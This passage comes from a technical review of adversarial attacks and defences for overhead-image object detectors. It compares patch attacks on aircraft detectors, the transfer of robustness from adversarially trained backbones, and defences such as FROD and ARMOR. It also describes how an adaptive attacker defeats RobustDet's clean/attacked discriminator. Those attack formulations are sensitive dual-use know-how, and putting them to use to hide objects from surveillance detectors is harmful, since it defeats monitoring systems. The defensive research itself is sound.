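| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0 |
| TOOD | 0.819 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.704 | 0 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

Without a patch, SSD is the most confident of these four detectors, but it loses most of that confidence when the patch lies on the aircraft. YOLOv5n is the least confident without a patch, and three of the four attacks barely change its confidence.

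Among all 20 detectors, a different one also does best against each attack. The Swin-based detector does best against the patch by Thys and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN against APPA on the aircraft, Faster R-CNN against APPA beside it, and VarifocalNet against CBA. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 are the top two on clean DOTA images and under all seven kinds of natural noise in the benchmark, including rain, snow and fog, but neither is in the top five against CBA or against APPA beside the aircraft. For these detectors, clean accuracy predicts resistance to bad weather much better than resistance to attacks.

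With only 18 aircraft, small differences in average confidence mean little. Missing one aircraft previously detected with a confidence of 0.9 lowers the average by 0.05. The same average can also result from different outcomes for individual aircraft. VarifocalNet's 0.438 under CBA could mean that it found all 18 with low confidence, or that it found half of them with high confidence and missed the rest.

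Like the patch study by Czaja's group, the physical results lack a control with a blank sheet of the same size. The CBA pattern computed on YOLOv2, an old and weak detector, can partly serve as one. It left YOLOv3 at 0.879 and all five versions of YOLOv5 above 0.82, while the pattern computed on YOLOv5n lowered YOLOv3 to 0.202 and the other YOLOv5 versions to between 0.198 and 0.391. The design of the pattern must therefore account for most of the damage to these detectors. RepPoints fell to zero under both patterns, so covering the ground may have been enough to defeat it.

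Mei and colleagues also pasted patches into image files and measured AP, using each detector's output on the clean images as the reference, so clean AP is always 100%. This method does not count aircraft that the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the attack, but it also gives poor and good detectors the same clean score.

In this digital test, the four attacks were about equally effective, except that off-target patches had a weaker effect on YOLOv2, and Faster R-CNN was among the easier detectors to fool. In the physical test, by contrast, CBA was by far the strongest attack, and Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector against one attack and the second most robust against another. CBA's pattern was also placed differently, outside the targets in the digital test and across the background in the physical one.

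### Patches borrowed from other detectors

In the physical results, attackers with full access to a detector often do worse than attackers without it, even though they could reuse the same patches. Mask R-CNN kept an average confidence of 0.867 under the Thys patch computed on Mask R-CNN itself, which placed it fourth in the ranking. The Thys patch computed on TOOD lowered its average confidence to 0.251.

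The CBA ranking has the same problem. VarifocalNet is first with 0.438, but the patterns computed on YOLOv5n, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5x hid all 18 aircraft from it. Faster R-CNN is second with 0.264, but the patterns computed on SSD and Cascade R-CNN also hid every aircraft from it. The white-box attack evidently did not find the best pattern for these detectors, so a high rank may only mean that the attack was poorly suited to the model.

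AutoAttack's rule, that an image must survive every attack in the ensemble, avoids this problem and would work for patches too. If $c_d(s)$ is the average confidence of detector $d$ under the pattern computed on detector $s$, then a more cautious score is

$$\min_{s}\; c_d(s).$$

Under CBA, this puts YOLOv5m first with 0.343, while every other detector scores 0.112 or less. YOLOv5m does not appear in the published top five, although its white-box score of 0.422 alone would have put it second. All five versions of YOLOv5 share one entry in the ranking, which may explain the omission.

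Mei and colleagues suggest that a patch computed on a weak detector captures only what is needed to fool that detector, and YOLOv2's CBA results fit this explanation. Testing with only YOLOv2 as the substitute would have made YOLOv5 look nearly immune to CBA.

### Faint noise for classifiers, patches for detectors

These results don't establish that detectors are more robust than classifiers, even though the classifiers' accuracy was less than 0.05% and the detectors' confidences were 0.4 to 0.9. AutoAttack was applied to the classifiers' exact pixel values, whereas the patches used against the detectors had to work after printing and imaging. Accuracy and confidence are also different measures, and the detector test used 18 model aircraft instead of 5,000 images.

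The benchmark attacks classifiers only with faint noise and detectors only with patches, so it can't show which task is more vulnerable to the same attack. Because none of the models were trained for robustness, it also can't show which task is harder to defend or whether robustness carries over from a classifier to a detector.

The literature that Mei and colleagues review has the same split. They list 16 attacks on overhead classifiers and describe 14 as invisible pixel changes across the whole image, but one of those is the patch study by Czaja's group, so the correct number is 13. Of the 15 attacks they list on overhead detectors, 12 use patches and none uses ordinary pixel noise across the image. The other three change the image's style or manipulate pan-sharpening, which merges a sharp greyscale image with a coarser colour one. Seven of the detector attacks include a physical test,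 compared with none of the classifier attacks.

This split arose partly because adversarial examples were first found in digital image classification, and much of the later work stayed with that setting. The other reason is that someone who attacks a detector usually wants to hide an object on the ground, which requires something that can be printed or painted. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training detectors against physical attacks, notes that most work on adversarial training deals with classifiers and whole-image perturbations, which researchers generally consider physically infeasible.

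Recent attacks on overhead detectors are physical. *ColorFD* (2026) presents a black-box attack that aims to make objects disappear, tested on 100 DIOR images containing 407 aircraft. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) studies patches against vehicle detectors and still calls overhead detection a "relatively underexplored attack surface". Work on defence also covers imperceptible perturbations. Ci, Liu and colleagues train overhead detectors against them in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*.

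### What a matched experiment would need

Whole-image attacks on detectors are no harder to run than those on classifiers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) attacks detectors using BIM and PGD with a budget of 8/255, a step size of 0.01 and up to 20 steps. Its images come from PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday photographs.

No benchmark seems to attack both classifiers and detectors on overhead images. *Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, by the GitHub user xuxiangsun, offers 2,000 test images from DIOR and 2,000 validation images from DOTA for attacks on detectors, but has no classification counterpart. UAE-RS covers classification and segmentation, but not detection.

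A matched experiment could use a single detection dataset such as DIOR. The classifier would receive a crop around each object and name its class, and the detector would search a tile of the same size containing the same object. Both would use the same backbone architecture and pre-training images. Both would face PGD attacks with equal budgets and step counts, and a patch of fixed size in metres at a fixed position relative to the object. For the detector, the tester would run each attack on the classification loss, on the box loss and on their sum, and keep the most damaging result.

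The classifier would need two kinds of training, ordinary and adversarial. The detector would need three:

- ordinary training throughout;
- a backbone from the adversarially trained classifier, followed by detector training on clean images only;
- adversarial training of the detector itself.

With two attacks, that makes ten scores. The second kind of detector training measures transfer, because any gain over the first must come from the classifier's robustness. The third would show how much robustness the detector can gain when trained for it directly.

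Accuracy and AP are not comparable, so the experiment would also need a common score. One option is to count objects. Let $J$ be the set of objects that all five models handle correctly without an attack. For task $t$, training method $h$ and attack $a$, the score is

$$S_t(h,a)=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\mathbf{1}[\text{object } j \text{ is still correct under attack } a].$$

The classifier is correct if it gives the right label, and the detector is correct if it produces a box that counts as correct for AP50 and has a confidence above a preset threshold. The score does not count false detections on empty ground, so the tester would have to report those separately.

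The share of robustness that transfers under attack $a$ is then

$$T(a)=\frac{S_{\text{det}}(\text{robust backbone},a)-S_{\text{det}}(\text{ordinary},a)}{S_{\text{cls}}(\text{adversarial},a)-S_{\text{cls}}(\text{ordinary},a)}.$$

If adversarial training protected 40 more of every 100 objects from attack in the classifier, and reusing the classifier's backbone protected 10 more of every 100 in the detector, $T$ would be 0.25. The ratio is meaningful only when the classifier's gain is well above zero, which it may not be for patch attacks.

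Crops around single objects are also simpler than the land-use scenes in AID, where the label depends on the whole arrangement of buildings, roads and vegetation. Training a second classifier on scenes and testing it with the same PGD settings would show whether the result holds for scene classification.

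## Object detectors built on adversarially trained classifiers

Nobody appears to have run such a matched experiment on overhead images, but two groups have run parts of it on everyday photographs. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) attached a detection head to a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier, then trained the whole detector adversarially. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) started from the same kind of backbone but mostly used ordinary detector training, which makes theirs the stricter test of transfer.

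### Two stages of adversarial training

The first stage in Li, Chen and Hu's recipe is adversarial training of a classifier on ImageNet. They took their ResNet-50 from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which released a set of such networks. In the second stage, a detection head replaces the classification layer, and the detector trains on attacked detection images. The backbone has a lower learning rate than the head. With backbone weights $\theta$ and head weights $\omega$, a plain gradient step is

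$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_b\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}(x+\delta),\qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega-\eta_h\nabla_\omega\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}(x+\delta),\qquad \eta_b<\eta_h.$$

A new head starts from random weights, so its first gradients carry little useful information for the backbone. At the full learning rate, these gradients could undo much of what the backbone learned in the first stage. After $K$ steps at backbone learning rate $\eta_b$, the backbone has moved at most $\eta_b\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_k\|$, so a lower rate tends to keep it closer to its robust starting point. Setting $\eta_b=0$ freezes the backbone.

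The first stage also makes up for a shortage of detection data. The usual PASCAL VOC training set has about 16,000 images, while ImageNet has over a million. The overhead detection datasets DIOR and DOTA are also far smaller than ImageNet.

### Results on PASCAL VOC

The main test used Faster R-CNN with a budget of 8/255. The attacker maximized the classification part of the detection loss.

| Backbone at the start | Adversarial training on VOC | Clean AP50 | AP50 under attack |
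|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | whole detector | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| adversarially trained | whole detector, slower backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| adversarially trained, frozen | everything except the backbone | 64.5 | 30.0 |

Starting from a robust backbone added 13.2 points under attack and 11.2 points on clean images. Robustness normally reduces clean accuracy, and all three detectors lost some because they were trained on attacked images. The clean gain reflects a smaller loss in the detectors with a robust backbone.

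The frozen backbone gives the best evidence of transfer in this table, because it never trained on a detection image, attacked or clean, and its detector still gained 11.0 of the 13.2 points. Both detectors with a robust backbone kept about 46% of their clean AP50 under attack, compared with 32% for the detector that started from an ordinary backbone. Letting the backbone adapt to VOC therefore seems to have improved detection in general, without increasing the share of clean AP50 that the detector keeps under attack.

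However, the rest of the frozen-backbone detector was trained on attacked images. The table shows that robust classification features are a good basis for a robust detector, but Li, Chen and Hu did not test whether those features are enough when the head is trained only on clean images.

The figures also cover only one kind of attack at one budget. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that adversarial training of detectors usually depends on a specific attack objective, budget and detection loss, which may limit how well it works against new attacks or on other architectures.

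### Small and large objects on COCO

Li, Chen and Hu also broke down their MS-COCO results by object size, at a budget of 4/255. COCO's usual AP is an average over several overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is lower than AP50.

| Object size | Clean AP | AP under attack | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 15.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 37% |
| large | 40.7 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 55% |

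They conclude that robustness by object size follows clean accuracy, because detectors are worse at small objects both on clean images and under attack. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the attack also removed a larger share of the small-object AP. Large objects kept 55% of their clean AP. If small objects had kept the same share, they would have scored 8.2 instead of 5.6. Large objects still lost more AP points because their clean AP was higher.

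The 37% is less certain than the 55% because it is calculated from a low score, so one more point of AP under attack would have raised it to 44%. The gap still matters for overhead images, because cars in them often cover fewer than 32 × 32 pixels, COCO's threshold for a small object. If either percentage carries over to a detector of cars in aerial images, it is more likely to be the 37%. Consistent with this, the penalty used by Chan-Hon-Tong's group helped overhead detectors less with smaller objects.

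### The errors that remain

Under attack, the detectors mainly missed objects or took background for objects. Confusing one class with another was a smaller problem.

ImageNet and land-use classifiers learn to choose between named classes, and nearly every training image fits one of them. Neither classifier has a class for "nothing here". A detector has to decide whether an object is present at thousands of positions in each image, and its head has to learn this from the detection data. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated in the part of the task that adversarial training of a classifier covers least. This could be a larger problem in overhead images, where sparse tiles are almost entirely background.

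The more robust classifier made the more robust detector. Li, Chen and Hu compared two backbones that classified 36.4% and 48.8% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack. The detectors built on them had an AP50 under attack of 25.5 and 32.4, respectively. The difference was 12.4 points between the classifiers and 6.9 points between the detectors, but accuracy and AP50 are different measures, so this doesn't mean that half of the robustness was lost. With only two backbones, it is hard to tell how much of the detectors' difference comes from robustness and how much from other properties of the networks, such as architecture or clean accuracy.

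### Attacking the earlier robust detectors again

Li, Chen and Hu also re-evaluated three earlier defences, MTD, CWAT and AARD, and concluded that work on robust detectors had given a false sense of security.

MTD and CWAT are forms of adversarial training. As Awais and colleagues explain, MTD treats detection as two tasks whose gradients can point in different directions. It computes one perturbation $\delta_{\text{cls}}$ against the classification loss and another, $\delta_{\text{box}}$, against the box loss, and trains on whichever does more damage overall:

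$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta'\in\{\delta_{\text{cls}},\,\delta_{\text{box}}\}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}(x+\delta').$$

CWAT splits the loss by object and balances it across classes. In a street scene with 20 cars and one bicycle, this prevents the attack from concentrating on the cars.

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (AARD), Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) argue that clean and attacked images pull a detector's weights in conflicting directions. Their detector, RobustDet, includes a small network, the adversarial image discriminator, that classifies each image as clean or attacked. The detector's convolutions then use different weights depending on the result. Another component reconstructs the image from its features to keep those features consistent. The researchers reported "reliable robustness" without the large drop in performance on clean images that they saw with MTD.

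The weak point is the discriminator. Let $a(x)$ be its output and $w(a)$ the weights that the detector uses as a result. An attacker who knows the design can look for a perturbation that damages detection while the discriminator still takes the image for a clean one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}\big(w(a(x+\delta)),\,x+\delta\big)\quad\text{with } a(x+\delta)\approx a_{\text{clean}}.$$

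When Li, Chen and Hu bypassed AARD's discriminator, the detector processed attacked images with the weights meant for clean ones, and its claimed robustness disappeared. Their own recipe, which adds nothing to the detector's structure, was clearly more robust than the earlier methods. The purifiers tested on UAE-RS could have a similar weakness.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original claim three years after the re-evaluation. It reports that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images, using the scores from Dong and colleagues' own evaluation. Anyone who relies on such a summary to choose a defence for an overhead detector could pick RobustDet, which failed under an adaptive attack.

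### A robust backbone with ordinary detector training

Awais and colleagues first tried the simplest form of transfer. They built two RetinaNet detectors, which predict all boxes in one pass, one with an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone and the other with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They then trained both detectors on VOC without adversarial examples, updating three of the backbone's four blocks of layers. On clean images, AP50 was 64.8 with the ordinary backbone and 59.6 with the robust one. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, these scores fell to 0.01 and 0.39, so almost none of the backbone's robustness transferred to the detector.

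When an adversarially trained backbone is trained further with the ordinary detection loss, it gradually replaces its stable features with more fragile ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting of robustness. It happens because the loss rewards any feature that helps on clean images, however easily an attacker could change it, and nothing in the loss penalizes the backbone for losing its stable features.

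Two small changes prevented much of the loss. The first was to retrain at most one block of the backbone, since robustness fell with every additional block. The second concerned batch normalization, which rescales each feature $h$ in the network using a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ collected during training:

$$h'=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

A perturbation that shifts $h$ by $\Delta$ shifts $h'$ by $\gamma\Delta/\sigma$. Detector training often freezes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at their ImageNet values, which may fit the new images badly. Updating them on VOC raised AP50 under attack from 10.2 to 20.3 and clean AP50 from 64.1 to 67.1. Overhead images differ from ImageNet photographs in colour, texture and scale much more than VOC images do, so updating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ could matter even more for an overhead detector.

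FROD makes both changes but does not train the detector adversarially. A second version, FROD-DAT, trains on images attacked in a single step for the last 20 of its 50 epochs. It also adds an imitation loss that penalizes the backbone for diverging from a frozen copy of itself. The table compares both versions with earlier methods on VOC, using RetinaNet.

| Training | Clean AP50 | FGSM, class loss | PGD-10, class loss | PGD-10, box loss | Training time |
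|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1× |
| MTD, fast version | 46.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 2.8× |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 13.5× |
| FROD | 67.1 | 49.8 | 20.2 | 35.8 | 1× |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 53.4 | 25.2 | 41.9 | 1.9× |

Under PGD-10 on the classification loss, FROD scores about two points below CWAT and achieves about 90% of CWAT's gain over ordinary training. Its clean AP50 is almost 16 points higher, and it needs no extra training time. This is the strongest evidence that robustness can transfer from a classifier to a detector, at least when most of the backbone is left unchanged.

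However, PGD-10 may overstate FROD's robustness. FROD loses 30 points between one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD-10, while CWAT loses 10. FROD's score may drop further with 50 steps or several random starting points, which Awais and colleagues did not test, so its near-tie with CWAT may not hold under a stronger attack.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Awais and colleagues write that FROD outperforms CWAT under attack, but in their table it scores slightly lower. They report that clean AP rises as more of the backbone is retrained, yet the detector with three retrained blocks had a clean AP50 of 59.6, compared with 64.1 for FROD without the batch normalization update. An ordinary detector scores 75.2 in one comparison and 64.8 in another. Different settings could explain this, but comparisons between the two sets of runs are unreliable.

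On COCO, where the detector learns 80 classes instead of 20, inheritance alone did less well. FROD's AP50 was 41.5 on clean images and 12.1 under PGD-10 on the classification loss. FROD-DAT had 35.6 and 15.3, and CWAT had 14.2 under attack. On VOC, Faster R-CNN with FROD kept 16.9 points under attack, compared with 20.2 for RetinaNet, but with FROD-DAT the two detectors were almost equal.

The imitation loss was a poor substitute for freezing. Without adversarial training, detectors that used it scored only 9 to 10 points under attack, about half of FROD's result. Awais and colleagues also found that FROD-DAT did best when its training attack used only the classification loss. They suggest that this is because the backbone had previously been exposed only to such attacks. But the test attack also used the classification loss, so the match between the training and test attacks would explain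 the result equally well.

### When frozen features stay robust

Freezing works only if the features remain stable on the new images. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out the condition for a classifier with a single linear layer on top of a pre-trained network. If $g(x)$ are the features and $W_j$ the weights for class $j$, the class scores are $f_j(x)=W_j\cdot g(x)$. An attack changes the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $j$ to

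$$f_y(x+\delta)-f_j(x+\delta)=f_y(x)-f_j(x)+(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big).$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term can't reduce the lead by more than $\|W_y-W_j\|_2\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$. The label is therefore safe as long as

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2<\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

The left side depends only on the pre-trained network and the image. Nern and colleagues find its largest value within the budget for each image, then average these values over a dataset to get the adversarial sensitivity score. The score requires no labels, so anyone can calculate it before training on the new task.

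Researchers took networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, or on ImageNet, and adapted them to three other classification tasks. In one version they trained only the last layer, and in the other they fine-tuned the whole network with ordinary, non-adversarial training.

| Pre-training and new task | Sensitivity before fine-tuning | Frozen: clean | Frozen: robust | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: robust |
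|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% | 56.2% | 95.1% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 90.1% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 98.6% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 85.8% |

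The first three rows are consistent with FROD, since ordinary fine-tuning destroyed much of the robustness and freezing preserved it. In the next two rows, fine-tuning did better than freezing. The second network had a sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet, but its features were far less stable on the tiny CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, which were enlarged to ImageNet's size, so freezing preserved features that were no longer robust. On Intel Image, which contains ordinary photographs of landscapes and streets, sensitivity stayed low and both methods worked.

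Freezing a robust ResNet-50 may or may not work for overhead images, which are sharper than enlarged CIFAR-10 images but have a viewpoint unlike almost anything in ImageNet. Measuring the network's sensitivity on a few hundred DIOR tiles would give some indication, although Nern and colleagues tested the sensitivity score only for classification.

Their proof also doesn't cover a detection head, which has several nonlinear layers and usually takes features from several depths of the backbone. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its final label stable, but the loss doesn't directly require stable features in intermediate layers. A tester would therefore have to measure sensitivity at every layer the head uses. The condition is conservative even for linear classifiers, since only 13.4% of the CIFAR-10 images satisfied it with the frozen CIFAR-100 network, although 42.2% withstood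 the attack.

### Clean photographs, bad weather and patches

Two other studies put adversarially trained backbones into detectors without attacking the result. Salman and colleagues tested whether robust networks learn more generally useful features. They trained Faster R-CNN on VOC with one ordinary ResNet-50 and twelve robust ones, and on COCO with one ordinary and three robust ones. The best robust backbone had higher clean-image AP than the ordinary one on both datasets. Picking the best of twelve on VOC favours the robust side, since some would score above average by luck.

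In Salman and colleagues' classification tests, the best training budget varied widely between datasets. They suspect that tasks relying on fine detail need a smaller budget, because a network trained to ignore small changes also ignores small differences between classes. If the same holds for detection, a backbone for detecting small vehicles should probably be trained with a smaller budget than one for detecting stadiums, though this would make it somewhat less robust.

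Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fine-tuned four of Salman's networks on COCO and tested the detectors on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. The network with the smallest training budget performed best on corrupted ImageNet images, but the detector built on it lost the largest share of its AP. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training does not help robustness transfer. Their results also fit a more favourable reading, because detectors built on the more adversarially robust networks lost a smaller share of their AP, although their AP was lower to begin with.

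Yamada and Otani's other experiments support keeping changes to the backbone small. When they froze backbones trained on altered images to cope with corruption, the COCO detectors lost 16% to 22% of their AP under noise, compared with 36% for an ordinary backbone. In a separate test with full fine-tuning, a lower learning rate reduced both clean AP and the share of AP lost to corruption. Awais and colleagues found the same trade-off when they retrained fewer blocks.

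Patches are a harder test for a detector trained only against faint noise. *PBCAT* includes a comparison with AdvOD, which trains this way and is most likely Li, Chen and Hu's recipe. The comparison uses FCOS, another one-pass detector, and the table gives its AP50 under four attacks with visible patterns, some of them meant for clothing.

| Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
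| ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| AdvOD | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |

Training against faint noise helped against three of the four patterns, including the two that had completely defeated the ordinary detector, but it lowered AP under AdvPatch by 24 points. Part of that drop could come from lower AP on clean images, which adversarial training usually causes, but such a detector still can't be treated as generally safer against patches. PBCAT's own training, which includes patches, reached an AP of 58.0 under AdvPatch on the same Inria images.

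### No backbone from land-use images

The robust backbones in all of these detectors were trained on ordinary photographs. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that builds an overhead detector on a classifier adversarially trained on land-use scenes, so there is no direct test of whether robustness in scene classification transfers to overhead detection.

There is some evidence that remote sensing models inherit weaknesses from a shared backbone. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) presents an attack that manipulates individual neurons in a public pre-trained model. The attacker does not know the task or data used for fine-tuning, yet the resulting images also fool the fine-tuned models. According to the paper, the field has largely overlooked this risk. This does not show that robustness transfers as easily, because an attack needs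 only a few fragile features, whether they survive fine-tuning or are introduced by it.

Unlike an ImageNet backbone, a land-use backbone would have been trained on roofs, roads and vehicles viewed from above, so its features might be less sensitive to attack on DIOR or DOTA. But the usual scene datasets are tiny compared with ImageNet. Training on a scene label such as "parking" also does little to keep the features of each car stable, as long as the overall pattern is recognizable.

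An experiment could compare these effects using three backbones: one trained normally on ImageNet, one trained adversarially on ImageNet, and one trained adversarially on land-use scenes. With FROD's settings, each detector would take no more computation to train than an ordinary one. The robust ImageNet backbone is essential because, without it, a gain from the land-use backbone might come from adversarial training in general rather than from training on land-use scenes.

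## Robust training applied directly to overhead detectors

Two recent studies try to make an overhead detector robust by training the detector itself, without a robust classifier, but they defend against very different attackers. Ci and colleagues train against faint changes to the whole image, which require access to the image file. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) use fewer than 1,000 labelled images to train a car detector to withstand a printed sheet on a car roof.

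### Attacking the class, the box and the confidence

Many one-pass detectors, including the YOLO family, have a third output besides the class and the box. It is a confidence score, often called objectness, for whether there is any object at that position. An attacker who lowers this score far enough makes a car disappear, even if the class and the box stay correct. Ci and colleagues therefore generate training examples that attack all three outputs. In general form, such an attack looks for

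$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(p_j,c_j)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}(\hat b_j,b_j)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}(\hat s_j,1)\big],$$

where $\hat s_j$ is the confidence for object $j$ and $w_j$ is a weight that depends on its class.

The three losses can conflict. Suppose that, at one pixel, the gradient is +3 for the class loss and −2 for each of the other two. The sum is −1, so the attack darkens the pixel, which lowers the class loss even though that loss is the most sensitive to the pixel. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) was the first paper to treat detection as several tasks in this way. Its method, MTD, avoids the conflict by attacking one loss at a time. Ci's group adds confidence as a third task in its "multi-task maximization loss".

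The class weights follow an idea from *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), the paper that introduced CWAT. If each object's weight is one divided by the number of objects of its class in the image, 40 vehicles together count as much as one stadium. This also brings the training objective closer to mAP, which weights every class equally. An operator who only wants to find vehicles benefits less from this weighting.

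### How much the training loss contributes

Ci and colleagues report substantially higher mAP under PGD on DIOR and PASCAL VOC, better resistance to white-box and black-box attacks, and high accuracy on clean images. Their abstract omits the mAP values, perturbation budget, number of PGD steps, step size, and how the backbone was pre-trained. The re-evaluation of MTD and CWAT in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* is therefore the best guide to what such a loss can achieve.

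Li, Chen and Hu found that earlier evaluations had used FGSM or a PGD attack whose step size equalled the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Starting from an unperturbed image, such an attack can only change each pixel value by $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$. Steps of $\epsilon/4$ allow nine possible changes, so the attack can make finer corrections. Of the four step sizes they tried, $\epsilon/4$ did the most damage. They chose PGD with 20 steps of this size as their standard attack instead of AutoAttack, which is slow on detectors.

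The table shows AP50 on VOC under attacks on the class loss with a budget of 8/255. "Plain adversarial" means training on attacks against the ordinary detection loss, without special weights or a choice between tasks.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, attacked | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, attacked | Faster R-CNN with robust backbone, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | – |
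| plain adversarial | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 32.2 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 32.2 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | – | – | – |

Neither the multi-task attack nor the class weights changed AP50 under attack by more than about a point compared with plain adversarial training. Starting from a robust backbone added 12.6 to 13.2 points, whichever loss was used to train the detector. Class balance could matter more on DIOR than on VOC, and attacking the confidence output might also help. Still, the contribution of the loss designed by Ci's group is best measured against plain adversarial training on the same backbone, because a comparison with an undefended detector would also include the backbone's effect.

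RobustDet's results in the same re-evaluation are a reason for caution about the other half of the claim, high accuracy on clean images. Li, Chen and Hu changed only the step size, and RobustDet's AP50 under attack fell from the 41.5 its developers had reported to 0.7. It was also the only defended detector in the table with nearly ordinary AP50 on clean images. All the detectors that withstood the attack lost at least ten points on clean images, even with a robust backbone. A detector could combine high clean accuracy with a large gain under PGD, but the first check should be whether it withstands a PGD attack with 20 small steps.

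Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that defences for detectors lag behind those for classifiers, and they attribute this to the lack of a standard evaluation.

### A few hundred labelled images

DIOR and VOC each provide more than 10,000 training images, but many operators have far fewer. Wang and colleagues point out that raw aerial footage is plentiful but labels are not, because every site has its own camera angle, altitude and lighting, and someone has to draw the boxes by hand. Their two datasets have 843 and 541 images. CIFAR-10, a common test set for classifier defences, has 60,000 images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

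A shortage of data hurts robust training more than ordinary training. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* states that adversarial training needs a lot of data and that a significant gain may require exponentially more. Wang and colleagues tried to fine-tune their detector adversarially on the small datasets, using two existing methods. Training was highly unstable and the results were bad in all settings, so they left the results out of their tables. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the data, the settings or the starting model caused the failure.

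Generative models don't solve the problem either. Some methods train on adversarial changes that keep images realistic, using a generative model to learn what realistic images look like. According to Wang and colleagues, such a model needs about 10,000 images even when training starts from a pre-trained model.

### Black backgrounds and random patches

ARMOR replaces both expensive steps with simple image edits, using only the box labels that any detector needs anyway. It starts from YOLOv3, already trained on overhead images of cars from the COWC dataset, and fine-tunes it in three phases:

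1. ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site;
2. fine-tuning on the same images with everything outside the labelled boxes painted black;
3. fine-tuning on a mixture of the blackened and the original images.

Each car also gets a patch of random pixels in the middle of its box. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the boxes, a mask $m$ that is 1 inside the patches, and random pixels $u$, a training image in the second phase is

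$$x_{\text{train}}=(1-m)\odot M\odot x+m\odot u.$$

New random pixels replace $u$ in every pass through the data. Training doesn't search for a harmful pattern, so it avoids the extra gradient computations of adversarial training. The random patches are meant to teach the detector that a car with something on its roof is still a car. The black background is meant to stop the detector from relying on surroundings that happen to accompany cars. ARMOR also makes ten copies of each image with varied light, rain, snow or fog.

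The main test uses 780 training and 63 test images from a fixed camera above a side street. Wang and colleagues report AP and the average confidence over all real cars. A "transferred" patch is computed on the starting model by an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, while a "defence-aware" patch is computed on the final, defended detector. The table shows the scores as the parts of ARMOR are added one at a time.

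| Training | Confidence: clean | Transferred | Defence-aware | AP: clean | Transferred | Defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| With weather effects | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| With random patches too | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| With phase 2, no phase 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
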